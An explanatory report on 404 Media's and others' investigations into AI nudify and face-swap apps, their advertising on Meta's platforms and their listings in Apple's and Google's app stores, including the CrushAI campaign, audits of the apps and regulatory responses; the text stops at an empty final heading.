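# 404 Media's reporting on nudify apps, their advertising on Meta and their place in the app stores

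## What nudify apps are and how 404 Media investigates them

A nudify app, also called an undress app, is an app or website that uses artificial intelligence to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. A face-swap app puts one person's face on another person's body in a picture or video. Many people use face-swap apps to put a friend into a film scene, but the apps also work on pornography unless the developer has blocked it. Since 2024 the technology news site 404 Media has reported that developers advertise these tools on Instagram and Facebook and distribute them through Apple's and Google's app stores, and that students use them on classmates.

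Nudify apps use common techniques. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) trace "undress" features to inpainting, in which a model fills a region of a picture with new content. Photoshop offers inpainting as "generative fill". Other apps are general image or video generators, where the user uploads a photograph and types a request. A dual-use app has a harmless stated purpose but can also produce sexual fakes.

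Making a deepfake (a realistic AI-made picture or video of a real person) took hundreds of images of the person's face in 2017, but only one by 2022. Users of a face-swap app also need a picture or video to put the face on. One app cost $10 a month in 2022, and another cost $20 a month in 2024. *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (2026), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found subscriptions at $9.99 and $19.99 a week, though the group's testers got their results using only free features. Apple and Google keep up to 30% of what users pay inside an app.

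The fake image shows a real, recognisable person. Daffalla and colleagues list bullying, extortion and abuse by intimate partners among the uses of such images, and trauma, anxiety and stigma among the effects on victims. All of this can happen even if nobody believes the image is genuine. A student whose classmates share a fake nude of them still loses control over who sees them in a sexual way, and cannot prove to every viewer that the body is not theirs. The usual term, nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), therefore covers both genuine and AI-made sexual images created or shared without the consent of the person shown. Face swaps also wrong the performer whose body appears under the new face.

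### 404 Media and its argument

Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox founded 404 Media in August 2023 and own the company. TheWrap (2023) reported at the launch that all four had left Motherboard, Vice's technology and science section, after Vice's sale out of bankruptcy. In their founding statement, they promised a reader-supported business that would put some articles behind a paywall but keep those relying mainly on public records free. The site also carries advertising. According to Roush (2025), in *How 404 Media is navigating the economy*, the founders wrote in April 2025 that subscribers had paid for their full-time jobs from the start.

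Maiberg and Cole are the main reporters on nudify apps. Cole has covered the subject longest, and 404 Media describes her as the first journalist to uncover deepfakes, in 2017. Maiberg wrote the 2024 stories about ads on Instagram and face-swap apps in Apple's store, and worked with Koebler on the first school case.

A recurring claim in 404 Media's stories is that large technology companies profit from harmful AI tools. In April 2024, in *Instagram Advertises Nonconsensual AI Nude Apps*, Maiberg wrote that some of the most harmful AI tools are "not hidden on the dark corners of the internet" and that social media companies take money to promote them. Later that year, in *Apple's "Dual Use" Face Swap Problem*, Maiberg (2024) made a similar charge against Apple, which earns a share of each subscription. He accepted that similar tools exist elsewhere online and that nobody is likely to get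 rid of them all, but said "that's not where the harm is coming from".

It is well documented that large platforms carry nudify apps and advertisements for them, and earn money from both. The claim that most of the harm comes through these platforms is harder to establish. Maiberg cites a survey in which one in ten minors aged 9 to 17 said that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other minors, but he says the survey did not cover where the tools came from. For that he relies on his own reporting, including a case at a high school in Washington State where students found their app on TikTok. His reporting makes the claim plausible, especially for teenagers, who use these platforms heavily and may not know where else to look, but it does not show what share of fake nudes begin with a paid advertisement.

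### From the advertisement to the app

Maiberg and Cole first described the loophole in 2022, when both still worked at Motherboard. Their Vice story, *A Popular Face Swap App Is Advertising Deepfakes on Porn Sites*, covered an app with more than a million downloads. The developer pitched it in the app stores as a way to see a friend or a boss dancing, but advertisements for it on at least four pornographic sites offered "deepfake porn in a sec". The reporters tested the app and confirmed that it could do what the advertisements promised.

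Apple told Motherboard that it had no specific rule on deepfake apps and pointed to its general ban on content likely to humiliate or harm a person. Google replied that developers may not use sexually explicit ads to send people to a store listing. Neither company said whether it had acted, and the app was still in both stores when the story ran.

The Japan Times (2021) had already described the double pitch in December 2021. It quoted a store listing with the same line about a "best friend, colleague, or boss dancing", so it was probably the same app.

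Later cases mostly follow the same route:

1. The developer buys an explicit advertisement on a pornographic site or a social network. On pornographic sites an ad network, a middleman between advertisers and websites, often places it. The operators of one such site told Motherboard that they could not screen thousands of advertisers themselves.
2. A click on the advertisement leads to the tool's own website or to a listing in an app store.
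3. The listing has nothing sexual in it, and often carries an age rating suitable for children. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found one app in January 2026 that Google rated as fit for everyone. The developer's recurring advertisement on Meta's platforms put an actress's face on a woman about to perform a sex act.
4. The user installs the app and pays through the store, which keeps its share.

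This splits the evidence between two sets of reviewers. App review, the checks that Apple or Google applies before and after listing an app, covers the app and its store page but not the explicit advertisement, which runs on a platform that neither company controls. Ad review, the mostly automated checks that a platform applies to paid advertisements, can also miss ads for these apps. Meta said in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that some advertisers use innocent pictures to get past its nudity detection and others register new web addresses as soon as it blocks the old ones.

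Apple and Google base their app stores' age ratings on developers' own descriptions of the apps, according to Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), so the ratings offer little protection.

The split explains a good deal, but it does not fully excuse the app stores. Maiberg points out that there is no technical difference between an innocent face swap and a pornographic one, so a reviewer who tests an app only on holiday photographs will see nothing wrong. But a reviewer could also test it on a nude image. When Motherboard did the equivalent in 2022 with a rival face-swap app, the app blocked the attempt and displayed a warning about inappropriate content. The stores could have made this kind of safeguard a condition of listing without ever seeing an advertisement.

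Some developers use a newer tactic that would defeat even that test. They submit a harmless app and reveal its sexual functions only after approval, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch". Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as innocent tools and showed a hidden deepfake interface after installation. Apple removed 19 apps after that investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

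### What the platforms already forbid

All three companies had written rules against most of this before 404 Media's stories or soon after the first of them.

Meta bans non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and the promotion of nudify apps. It says it had made the ban on promoting these apps more explicit by mid-2024, and that it also blocks links to nudify websites and hides results for search terms such as "undress".

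Google Play bans apps that degrade or objectify people, such as those that "claim to undress people or see through clothing". A separate policy bars developers from benefiting from deceptive or harmful advertising, and 404 Media reported that Google suspended a face-swap app under it. Google lists sexually explicit ads that lead to a store page as a common violation of this policy.

Apple's position was less direct. The April 2026 version of its *App Review Guidelines* forbids pornographic material, content likely to humiliate a targeted person, and "hidden, dormant, or undocumented features". It also forbids misleading marketing outside the store, but its example is an app promoted for something it cannot do. Advertisements for nudify apps tend to describe the apps accurately, while the store pages are misleading.

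On 16 October 2026, Apple told developers that they must proactively prevent nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-made imagery, and restated its ban on changing an app's functions after approval (*Strengthening App Review Guidelines against nonconsensual intimate imagery and bait-and-switch apps*, 2026). The Tech Transparency Project notes that it had asked Apple for comment on its latest findings three days earlier.

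### How the reporters work

With the rules already in place, 404 Media's stories are mostly about enforcement, and the method suits that purpose.

404 Media's investigations can begin with an advertisement, such as one Maiberg saw while scrolling Reddit. He looked closer because he knew from experience that face-swap apps with money to spend on advertising often charge high prices for pornographic uses. 404 Media also asks readers and insiders for tips and builds on other people's findings.

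The most important of those people is Alexios Mantzarlis, who wrote the newsletter Faked Up and later moved to Indicator. In *Faked Up #16* (2024), he reported at least 222 advertisements on Meta's platforms for five undressing tools, each of which also had an app in Apple's or Google's store. A few weeks earlier, he had found 15 advertisements for such tools in Google Search. He was also the first to report on the nudify app CrushAI's advertising campaign, as 404 Media acknowledged in *Meta Sues Nudify App That Keeps Advertising on Instagram* (2025).

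If the advertisement ran on Facebook or Instagram, the reporters next check the Meta Ad Library, the company's public archive of advertisements. It shows who paid for an advertisement, where and when it ran, and whether Meta removed it. In April 2024, Maiberg saw that Meta had already taken down several advertisements of this kind, while others that openly invited users to create nudes stayed up. The removals are important evidence that Meta already knew about the problem.

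404 Media then tests the app. For the Reddit story, Maiberg paid for the app, gave it one image of a person, and had a convincing fake video about five minutes after seeing the advertisement. An advertisement alone does not show that an app works, since some "nudify" products are scams that cannot undress anyone.

Finally, the reporters write to the companies and record what happens. Reddit removed the advertisement. Apple asked for a link to the app, then removed the app after receiving it. Maiberg concluded that Apple had not known the app existed. That is the most likely explanation, but Apple has many face-swap apps in its store and would have needed to ask which one he meant even if it already knew about this one. 404 Media may also withhold an app's name, as it did with the one Google suspended, because the developer's website still offered the same service.

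A removal at the end of this process shows that there was a breach, that the company's own checks had missed it or left it standing, and in practice that the company agreed it was a breach. Other newsrooms have got the same result. In 2024 Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, found four apps that looked innocent in Apple's store while their makers promoted them on Facebook and Instagram as tools for undressing women. In January 2026 The Journal, an Irish news site, flagged a batch of similar advertisements to Meta, and they were deactivated.

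This method cannot show what share of nudify advertisements gets past Meta's ad review. A reporter who finds ten advertisements cannot tell whether the review stopped ten others or ten thousand, because outsiders cannot count advertisements that never ran. The reporter's feed is also not a fair sample. Vice reported in 2022 that people who click on one deepfake advertisement tend to receive more of them, and a reporter who covers the subject will click on many. Meta's Ad Library gives reach figures only for the European Union and the United Kingdom. Indicator found that one set of advertisements had reached 359,547 users there, but could only estimate from population that the worldwide figure was above a million.

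The audit by Daffalla and colleagues comes closer to giving a rate for the app stores. They searched both stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and tested the 155 that worked and let a user supply both images. They tried to put four AI-generated faces, male and female, light- and dark-skinned, onto AI-generated nude bodies in each app. Of the apps tested, 109 (70%) had no technical safeguard and allowed the swaps. The share was higher in Apple's store (80%) than in Google's (59%). Indicator adds that another 16 apps refused only some of the swaps.

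None of the apps described itself as a nudify app, a pattern Maiberg and Cole had reported from individual cases. The figure applies only to face-swap apps of this type, and it measures what the apps allow. Neither the audit nor the reporting can establish how many of their users make fake nudes.

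## The app-store removals of 2024 and the apps that came back

Apple and Google both removed nudify apps in 2024 after 404 Media investigated them. One of the apps on Google's store was a face-swap app whose developer advertised it on deepfake pornography websites. 404 Media reported that Google suspended it under its App Promotion policy, which prohibits harmful advertising. The policy let Google act on advertisements on other companies' websites without finding anything wrong with the app or its listing.

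On 22 April 2024 Maiberg published the story about Instagram advertisements for two websites and three apps in Apple's store. One advertisement, according to Quartz, used a picture of Kim Kardashian with the slogan "Undress any girl for free". Meta deleted the remaining advertisements after Maiberg asked it for comment. Apple removed the three apps later that week, but only after 404 Media sent it links to the apps and their advertisements.

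404 Media took the removals as a sign that the stores had become more willing to act. It also concluded that Apple could not find such apps by itself, which may be too strong. The Meta Ad Library is open to anyone, so Apple's staff could have searched it as Maiberg did. It is more likely that nobody at Apple was looking there.

In August 2024, Mantzarlis found that Google searches for "undress apps" or "best deepfake nudes" returned promoted results, or paid links. Google had recently tightened its advertising rules against this kind of content. It told 404 Media that it had reviewed "the ad in question" and permanently suspended the advertiser. Mantzarlis had counted 15 such advertisements, and it is unclear from Google's reply what happened to the rest.

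### The face-swap app on Reddit

The same month, Maiberg followed one app from an advertisement to a finished fake. He describes the advertisement in 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away*. It was a Reddit video that showed young women dancing and a user choosing pictures and videos to combine. According to the advertisement, users could take videos "even from your favorite website", and the site shown was a copy of Pornhub with the name changed.

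*Apple's "Dual Use" Face Swap Problem*, the newsletter edition of the story, reports that in Maiberg's five-minute test, the $20-a-month app fetched his chosen video directly from Pornhub. The developer could not easily call this misuse, since the advertisement had come close to suggesting it.

When Reddit removed the advertisement, it cited its ban on advertising sexually explicit content, products or services. Apple removed the app and answered Maiberg only on background, meaning he could report what it said but not quote it. Apple said it had built the App Store to be a safe and trusted place, and that AI apps must follow the same guidelines as every other app, including the ban on overtly sexual material. Maiberg asked more than once what Apple intended to do about face-swap apps in general, but Apple did not address the question.

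### Why a ban by stated purpose fails

Face-swap apps are difficult for stores to police because the same function makes innocent and pornographic swaps, and developers decide how their store listings describe it. A store that bans apps based on their stated purpose catches only the developers who state a forbidden one.

In an audit published in May 2026, Daffalla and colleagues read the store descriptions of the 155 face-swap apps they tested and sorted the apps by the use each developer promoted, such as entertainment or swaps with celebrities. They found no association between the promoted use and whether the app blocked nude images, so a reviewer who reads only the listings has almost no way to tell which apps block them.

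Maiberg had also argued that Apple should be suspicious of apps that charge a lot for something people can do elsewhere for free. The audit only weakly supports this. Of the 109 apps that allowed every nude swap, 61 required a purchase, compared with 9 of the 30 that blocked them all, but the average price was almost the same, at $5.47 and $5.30. The researchers found their apps through store searches, though, while Maiberg was writing about apps that buy ads, so price may be a better clue for those.

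Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated images, suggested two remedies to Maiberg. The first was for Apple to ban face-swap apps, which he said it should "probably" do because the vast majority of face-swap deepfakes are nonconsensual sexual images. Farid gave no figure, but Daffalla and colleagues cite a 2024 report that put the share at 96% for deepfakes in general. That figure may not apply to phone apps, where many of the results are jokes shared only in a group chat.

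A ban would end harmless uses along with harmful ones. It also wouldn't cover apps that undress people by other means, such as image generators that follow a typed request.

Farid's second remedy was a live check. The app would make users photograph themselves on the spot, confirm that a real person was in front of the camera, and swap only that face. Users could still put themselves into a film scene, but a student could no longer upload a classmate's picture. Users also could no longer swap a friend's face as a joke. Swaps of acquaintances are a real part of the market, since 45 of the 155 audited apps encouraged swaps with friends, family or other people the user knows. The check would not protect the performer whose body appears under the new face.

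A filter that blocks nude images would burden innocent users much less than either remedy, and developers can build one, since 30 apps blocked every attempt. Filters do make mistakes, and in half of the 16 apps that blocked only some of the test images, the filter failed only on people with dark skin. Some developers had not really tried, and their apps displayed a warning against explicit material but completed the swap anyway. Still, a required filter seems the best of the three options for face-swap apps.

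### How far the audit's figure reaches

Daffalla and colleagues used a method that, if anything, favored the developers. They acted as ordinary users, paying where an app required it, and did not try to trick the filters. When an app returned an unexplained error, they tried again with pictures of clothed people, and if that worked, they counted the app as blocking nudity.

However, they left out 265 of the 420 apps they had collected. Of these, 82 had no face-swap function, and 50 let users put a face only into scenes that the developer supplied. None of those 50 offered nude scenes, although 22 had sexually suggestive ones. Another 43 listings had disappeared before the test, and the stores may have removed some of them. The 109 failures are about a quarter of the apps the researchers found by searching for "face swap".

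The researchers think apps in Apple's store may have failed more often than those in Google's because Google required apps with generative AI to block forbidden content, while Apple had no specific rule of that kind at the time. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that nobody had designed the underlying AI models to avoid this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

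### What the Tech Transparency Project found in 2026

The audit covered a single point in time. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) has returned to the stores several times, so its work better shows whether removals last.

In January 2026 its staff searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". They tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared, using AI-made pictures of women who do not exist. They counted 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Of these, 38 were in both stores, making 64 different apps in total.

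TTP defined nudify apps broadly, including apps that would only put a woman in a bikini and some that it could not test for free but whose home screens offered templates for undressing people. Many of the apps it tested went much further. One dress-up app, with more than 10 million downloads, recognised a nude result as adult content and blurred it, then let the user tap to see it. Its developer, a Polish company, agreed that the app "should not behave in this way" and released a fix for Android the same day.

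Both companies asked TTP for its list and declined to comment to the group. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers that they risked removal. Google removed 31.

TTP, citing the analytics firm AppMagic, reported that the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. These are lifetime totals for every use of each app, including talking avatars, dance videos and ordinary face swaps. They do not measure how many fake nudes were made or how many people wanted to make one.

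A single app can change the total substantially. One face-swap app on TTP's list has more than 100 million installs on Android alone, about a seventh of the 705 million. TTP listed it for templates such as bikinis but did not test it because it had no free features. When Daffalla and colleagues tested the same app, it blocked three of their four nude images and failed on the dark-skinned man.

The $117 million revenue total has the same problem. If the stores took their full 30%, they earned about $35 million from these apps, but that is the most they could have made from nudify functions, and the true amount could be far lower.

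*Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, the Tech Transparency Project's second study, from April, covered apps that people can find by searching. TTP staff set up new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the first ten apps that came up for each. In Apple's store, 18 of 46 apps could undress a woman or put her in minimal clothing, as could 20 of 49 in Google's. The terms ranged from "deepnude" to the innocent "face swap", so the rate of about 40% describes these searches, not the stores as a whole.

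The stores' autocomplete also suggested search terms that led to more nudify apps. In three of the searches in Apple's store, the top result was an ad for a nudify app. This is harder to excuse than a missed listing, because Apple sells and places those ads itself. Google's store displayed a row of sponsored apps that included some of the most explicit TTP had seen.

The apps on the April list had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. Like January's, these totals include all of each app's downloads and revenue, whatever people used the app for. The two lists overlap, so adding their totals together would count some apps twice.

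Apple removed 15 apps and declined to comment. Google removed seven, and its spokesperson told 404 Media, which covered the study, that Google Play does not allow apps with sexual content and that the company's investigation was continuing.

TTP's April figures show that nudify apps were still easy to find less than three months after the two companies had removed dozens in January. TTP had no comparable search figures from before January, so it could not determine whether the stores now had fewer of these apps.

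Three apps from the January list came up again in Google's search results. Two would no longer produce a nude image but would still put the woman pictured in a bikini. The third was the popular face-swap app, whose lawyer said that Google had investigated it after the January report and found that it complied with every policy. So at least some of the apps that stayed or came back were less harmful than before. Most of the trouble seems to come from other apps, which developers can build cheaply on existing AI models. One developer in Tokyo told TTP that he had been using xAI's Grok to make images and had "no idea" that it could produce such extreme content.

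### San Francisco's demands

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* notes that most of the 13 presented themselves as face-swapping tools.

Chiu began by suing the owners of 16 nudify websites in August 2024, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024). The 2026 letters targeted the companies that distribute the apps and process the payments. California law applies to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids the making of nonconsensual deepfake pornography, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The letters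 gave the companies 28 days to get in touch and warned of civil penalties.

Two months earlier, Daffalla and colleagues had concluded that American law offers few ways to restrict this kind of software. Chiu's approach may avoid part of that difficulty because it depends on what the stores knew. His letters cited TTP's January and April reports as warnings that both companies had received. If a court accepts that reasoning, each new report sent to Apple or Google will make it harder for them to say they did not know.

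Apple replied that it bans nudify apps. It said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

### Apps that change after approval

A month later Apple removed the app Kromix, which its developer described as an "AI image styler". Paying users could upload a photograph of someone and place that person in pornographic scenes, including one the developer labelled as rape. TTP had found advertisements for the app on Meta's platforms, including one featuring a woman who closely resembled a prominent American politician. WIRED asked Apple and Meta about the advertisements.

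MacDailyNews' *Meta ran ads for AI app promising to 'Nudify' female politicians* (2026) reports that the developer ran 32 advertisements, most of which received fewer than ten impressions. Hardly anyone can have found the app through these ads, so TTP caught either a very new campaign or a failing one.

Apple said the developer had added the prohibited features after review (Mendes, 2026, *Apple pulls AI ‘nudify’ app promoted in Meta ads*). This is plausible, because a developer can switch on a function from its own server without sending Apple a new version to check. Apple also said that it "aggressively" works to find such apps and the accounts behind them. But 9to5Mac points out that Apple had recently removed a second app of this kind, also after WIRED had contacted the company.

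In October, while TTP was preparing further findings, Apple added a duty to keep out nonconsensual intimate images to guideline 1.2 and created a separate guideline, 2.5.19, for bait-and-switch apps. *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that developers who break the new guideline can lose both the app and their place in Apple's developer programme. Apple stressed that it had already banned nudify apps, according to Kommersant's *Apple усилит борьбу с приложениями для «раздевания» людей на фотографиях* (2026). The changes mainly made developers' duty more explicit and increased what they could lose.

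About two weeks later, WIRED reported on the network of more than 400 apps and websites with hidden deepfake tools. According to Gangwar, researchers traced it to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited. The count includes websites and apps from Google's store, so Apple's removal of 19 apps does not mean it left the other 380 or so in place.

Removing a single app also does less damage to a network of this size. A developer with only one app loses its business, at least for a while, when Apple takes the app down, whereas one with dozens loses a small part of its business and can treat the loss as a business expense. Closing accounts should be more effective, provided that Apple can tell which accounts belong to the same people. Neither account closures nor the new guideline helps Apple spot the hidden function in the first place. Its reviewers would have to open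 approved apps again later, from an ordinary customer's account, and test what they do.

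## CrushAI and the return of nudify advertisements on Meta

In late 2024 and early 2025, a nudify service called CrushAI, or Crushmate, ran thousands of advertisements on Meta's platforms, even though Meta says it reviews advertisements before they run. In principle, nudify advertisements are easier to screen than apps, because the service being sold is usually clear from the advertisement, while Apple's reviewers have to guess what an app will do after they approve it.

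404 Media published Maiberg's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic* on 15 January 2025, the same day as the Mantzarlis newsletter it builds on. Three of CrushAI's domains had about 240,000 visitors combined, and the traffic-analysis firm Similarweb estimated that 90% came from Facebook or Instagram. The domains had about 350 active advertisements on Meta's platforms and more than 5,000 in all, and CrushAI had been advertising there since at least early September.

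Most of the recent advertisements played a video that a woman had posted on Instagram or TikTok, paused it, and showed the service turning that frame into a nude. Many featured a well-known OnlyFans creator, and one featured a model with 3.2 million Instagram followers. The advertisements were therefore nonconsensual intimate imagery themselves, and Meta was distributing them for a fee whether or not anyone clicked.

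The 90% figure is good evidence that the advertisements worked, but weaker evidence that CrushAI had few customers from anywhere else. CrushAI advertised these three domains on Meta and used them to redirect people to its service, so most of their visitors would naturally come from Meta. A returning customer who went straight to the service might not appear in the figure.

### New pages and new addresses

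When Meta catches a nudify advertisement, it sometimes removes the account that bought it and tries to block other advertisements for the same web address. CrushAI responded by setting up more Facebook pages under invented names, with AI-generated profile pictures of ordinary-looking people. Those pages advertised new domains that led to the same service.

Meta removed the advertisements for the three domains after Mantzarlis flagged them. About 230 of the same advertisements, now pointing to a fourth domain, were still running when Maiberg's story appeared. Blocking known domains would miss these, but comparing them with the pictures and videos Meta had just removed should have caught them.

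New advertisements are harder to recognise. Mantzarlis explains in Indicator that some include only a few nude frames in a longer video, which makes software trained to spot sexual content less effective.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates influential algorithms, found that Meta promptly removed nude images when its testers posted them as ordinary users but left the same images up as paid advertisements. Meta replied that it prohibits nudity in both advertisements and ordinary posts and was removing what the researchers had shared with it, according to Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules*.

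404 Media concluded that Meta enforces a different standard when someone pays it. That is a fair description of the results. Meta could evidently recognise these images, so either it did not run the same checks on advertisements or it did not act on those checks in the same way.

The test does not show why. Meta may have wanted the money, or separate teams may have built systems that nobody connected. Meta may also have set a more lenient threshold for advertisements because wrongly rejecting one annoys a paying customer. That would also be a commercial motive, but a different one from wanting pornographic advertisements.

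### From Durbin's letter to the lawsuit

On 11 February 2025 Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. His letter (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) relies on 404 Media's article and cites Mantzarlis for traffic data on four domains. The domains had 263,119 visits in December 2024, 237,420 of them from Facebook or Instagram.

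Durbin asked Meta five questions, including how it verifies advertisers' identities and how it stops advertisements from redirecting people to prohibited services. He wanted answers by 11 March. 404 Media's *Senator Pushes Zuckerberg on "Perverse Abuse" of Nudify Ads* (2025) presented the letter as a result of the outlet's own reporting.

CBS News published its own investigation in early June. It found dozens of advertisements for nudify tools in Instagram Stories and estimated there were hundreds across Meta's platforms, according to Newser's *Meta Having Trouble Combating 'Nudify' Tools* (2025). One advertisement read, "How is this filter even allowed?" CrushAI was among the advertisers, according to CBS News' *Meta files lawsuit against maker of "nudify" app technology*. Meta removed the advertisements, deleted the pages behind them and blocked the web addresses.

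Days later Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind CrushAI, in Hong Kong. According to Duffy's *Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules*, the complaint describes a network of at least 170 business accounts, with more than 55 people managing over 135 Facebook pages. The advertisements mainly targeted the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Some had captions such as "erase any clothes on girls", which a simple text filter could have caught.

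Meta asked the court to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on its platforms. It said that investigating Joy Timeline, enforcing Meta's rules and answering regulators had cost it $289,000. Duffy's account does not include how much Joy Timeline had paid Meta for the advertisements. The case seems to rest on Meta's terms of service, so a win would protect Meta's platforms without closing CrushAI or compensating the women in the pictures.

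No outlet appears to have reported a ruling. When the Tech Transparency Project mentioned the suit in July 2026, it gave no outcome.

On the same day, Meta also announced that it had built a detector for nudify advertisements that contain no nudity, expanded the list of words and emojis its systems look for, and begun using matching technology to find copies faster. It said its staff had broken up four networks of accounts since January.

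Since the end of March, Meta had also passed more than 3,800 web addresses to other companies through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies, including Google, Discord and Snap, share information about child exploitation. This may help a company that has never come across a particular service, but CrushAI found web addresses easier to replace than anything else.

### Three counts of the same campaign

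Reports give three very different totals for CrushAI's advertisements, and all three could be right. In mid-January 2025, 404 Media could find more than 5,000 advertisements for three domains. Durbin's letter says that Meta ran at least 8,010 in the first two weeks of that year, a count Quartz attributes to Mantzarlis's research. Meta's complaint gives a total of more than 87,000, which includes every advertisement the company had traced to CrushAI's maker up to February.

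Meta's total is more than ten times either outside count. Differences in the dates and domains covered explain part of the gap, and the Meta Ad Library probably explains another part. In the United States, one of CrushAI's five main markets, most advertisements disappear from the library as soon as they stop running. Outside counts are therefore likely to miss many advertisements, and later counts of nudify advertisements are best read as minimums.

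### How much of this was 404 Media's doing

Mantzarlis found the traffic, and Meta took down the first batch of advertisements after he flagged them. 404 Media brought the matter to a larger audience. Mantzarlis thanked Maiberg for "being the reason legislators came across it", and Durbin's letter supports this, since it names 404 Media in its text and Mantzarlis only in a footnote.

It is less certain that the letter led to the lawsuit. Meta says it sued because Joy Timeline kept returning after repeated removals. CBS's report appeared only days before the suit, but Meta's count of the advertisements ends in February, so Meta was probably investigating well before CBS published. Meta included the cost of answering regulators in its losses, which suggests that official pressure mattered. 404 Media helped to create that pressure, and without its story the suit might have come later or not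 at all. Mantzarlis's work and whatever Meta had already found for itself also contributed.

### What the Take It Down Act covers

Meta's announcement also mentioned the Take It Down Act, which had become law in the United States a month earlier. According to 404 Media, Meta said the law was not its reason for acting.

The Act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal requirement in May 2026, according to The News International's *Meta ran 7,600 China-linked AI nudify ads, report says* (2026).

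The Act applies to a fake nude only if someone shares it or threatens to share it. It does not ban nudify apps or advertisements for them. It could probably apply to the CrushAI advertisements that show fake nudes of real influencers, but the influencer would have to find the advertisement and ask for its removal. CrushAI could also continue to advertise with pictures of clothed women.

### The advertisements after June 2025

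The day before Meta's announcement, Mantzarlis quickly found 13 active advertisements for a CrushAI website and more than 100 for other nudify services. Indicator has continued to count such advertisements since then.

| Period | Advertisements found | What they promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June to September 2025 | 4,215 | 15 services |
| 10 September to late 2025 | 9,156 | 11 tools |
| 4 December 2025 to January 2026 | 4,431 | 13 websites and 6 apps |
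| February to early September 2026 | 11,336 | Websites offering to undress people or put them in sexual videos |

Indicator (2025) found more than 25,000 nudify ads in 2025, including those it found before June. The first audit in the table averages about 1,400 ads a month and the last about 1,600, with higher rates in between. The audits followed different services, so these rates don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the problem was fading.

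Some evidence favours Meta. CrushAI alone ran 8,010 advertisements in two weeks of January 2025, and none of the later audits found anything near that pace. Meta may have stopped campaigns of that size, or the operators may have learned to spread their advertisements more thinly so that outsiders are less likely to find them.

In September 2025 Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that Meta had blocked one website's advertisements, but the same operator had already run 330 more through other pages. European Union law requires large platforms to show who paid for an advertisement, but some of these advertisements listed the payer as "ddd" or "111". The disclosures for Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate, so Meta was evidently able to collect better information.

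*Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found more than 600 identical nudify advertisements that Meta had shown to British users between April and July 2025. Part of that period predates the new matching technology, but identical copies are the easiest for any such system to match.

Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 advertisements in the latest audit and took no action on the other 1,616. The count excludes advertisements that ad review blocked, and it does not show how quickly Meta removed the others or whether they had already finished running.

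Of the advertisements, 5,909 (52%) promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and shared with Meta. Indicator (2026) concluded that Meta had apparently not used this information when it reviewed new advertisements.

In a letter to Zuckerberg on 1 April 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked for figures that outsiders lack: how many nudify advertisements Meta had identified through its own processes, how many reports users had sent in the past year, and how many employees worked on the problem. Durbin's questions had mostly been about safeguards, and Meta could answer them by describing its policies. Full answers to Ossoff's questions would give a better idea of how much Meta catches without outside help.

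### An approved agency and its clients

Some of the advertisements came through companies that Meta had chosen as partners. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese businesses that want to advertise on them generally go through one of eleven agencies authorised by Meta. In July 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* reported on one of these agencies, GatherOne.

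The researchers used the European disclosures that name an advertiser and payer to find 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne or its Hong Kong company. These pages had run 30,800 advertisements for face-swap and other AI apps. The researchers tested the apps they could still download and confirmed that 43 of the pages had run more than 7,600 advertisements for apps that could nudify women, which again includes putting them in bikinis. They tried only free features, and some apps had already left the stores, so the true number could be higher.

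Meta had removed advertisements from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen of the pages kept advertising afterwards. Many of the pages seemed to belong to people who do not exist, as CrushAI's had, but GatherOne paid for the advertisements. Meta knew the company well and had given it four industry awards in January.

GatherOne told the group that it had stopped accepting new advertising accounts for nudify, face-swap and AI-girlfriend services. Meta told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudify apps and that advertisers who break its rules risk being fined and losing their accounts.

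Only about 40 of the 11,336 advertisements in Indicator's latest audit seemed connected to GatherOne. Indicator looked mainly at websites and the Tech Transparency Project at apps, and they found largely separate sets of advertisements. Neither count was likely close to complete.

### Advertisements containing child sexual abuse material

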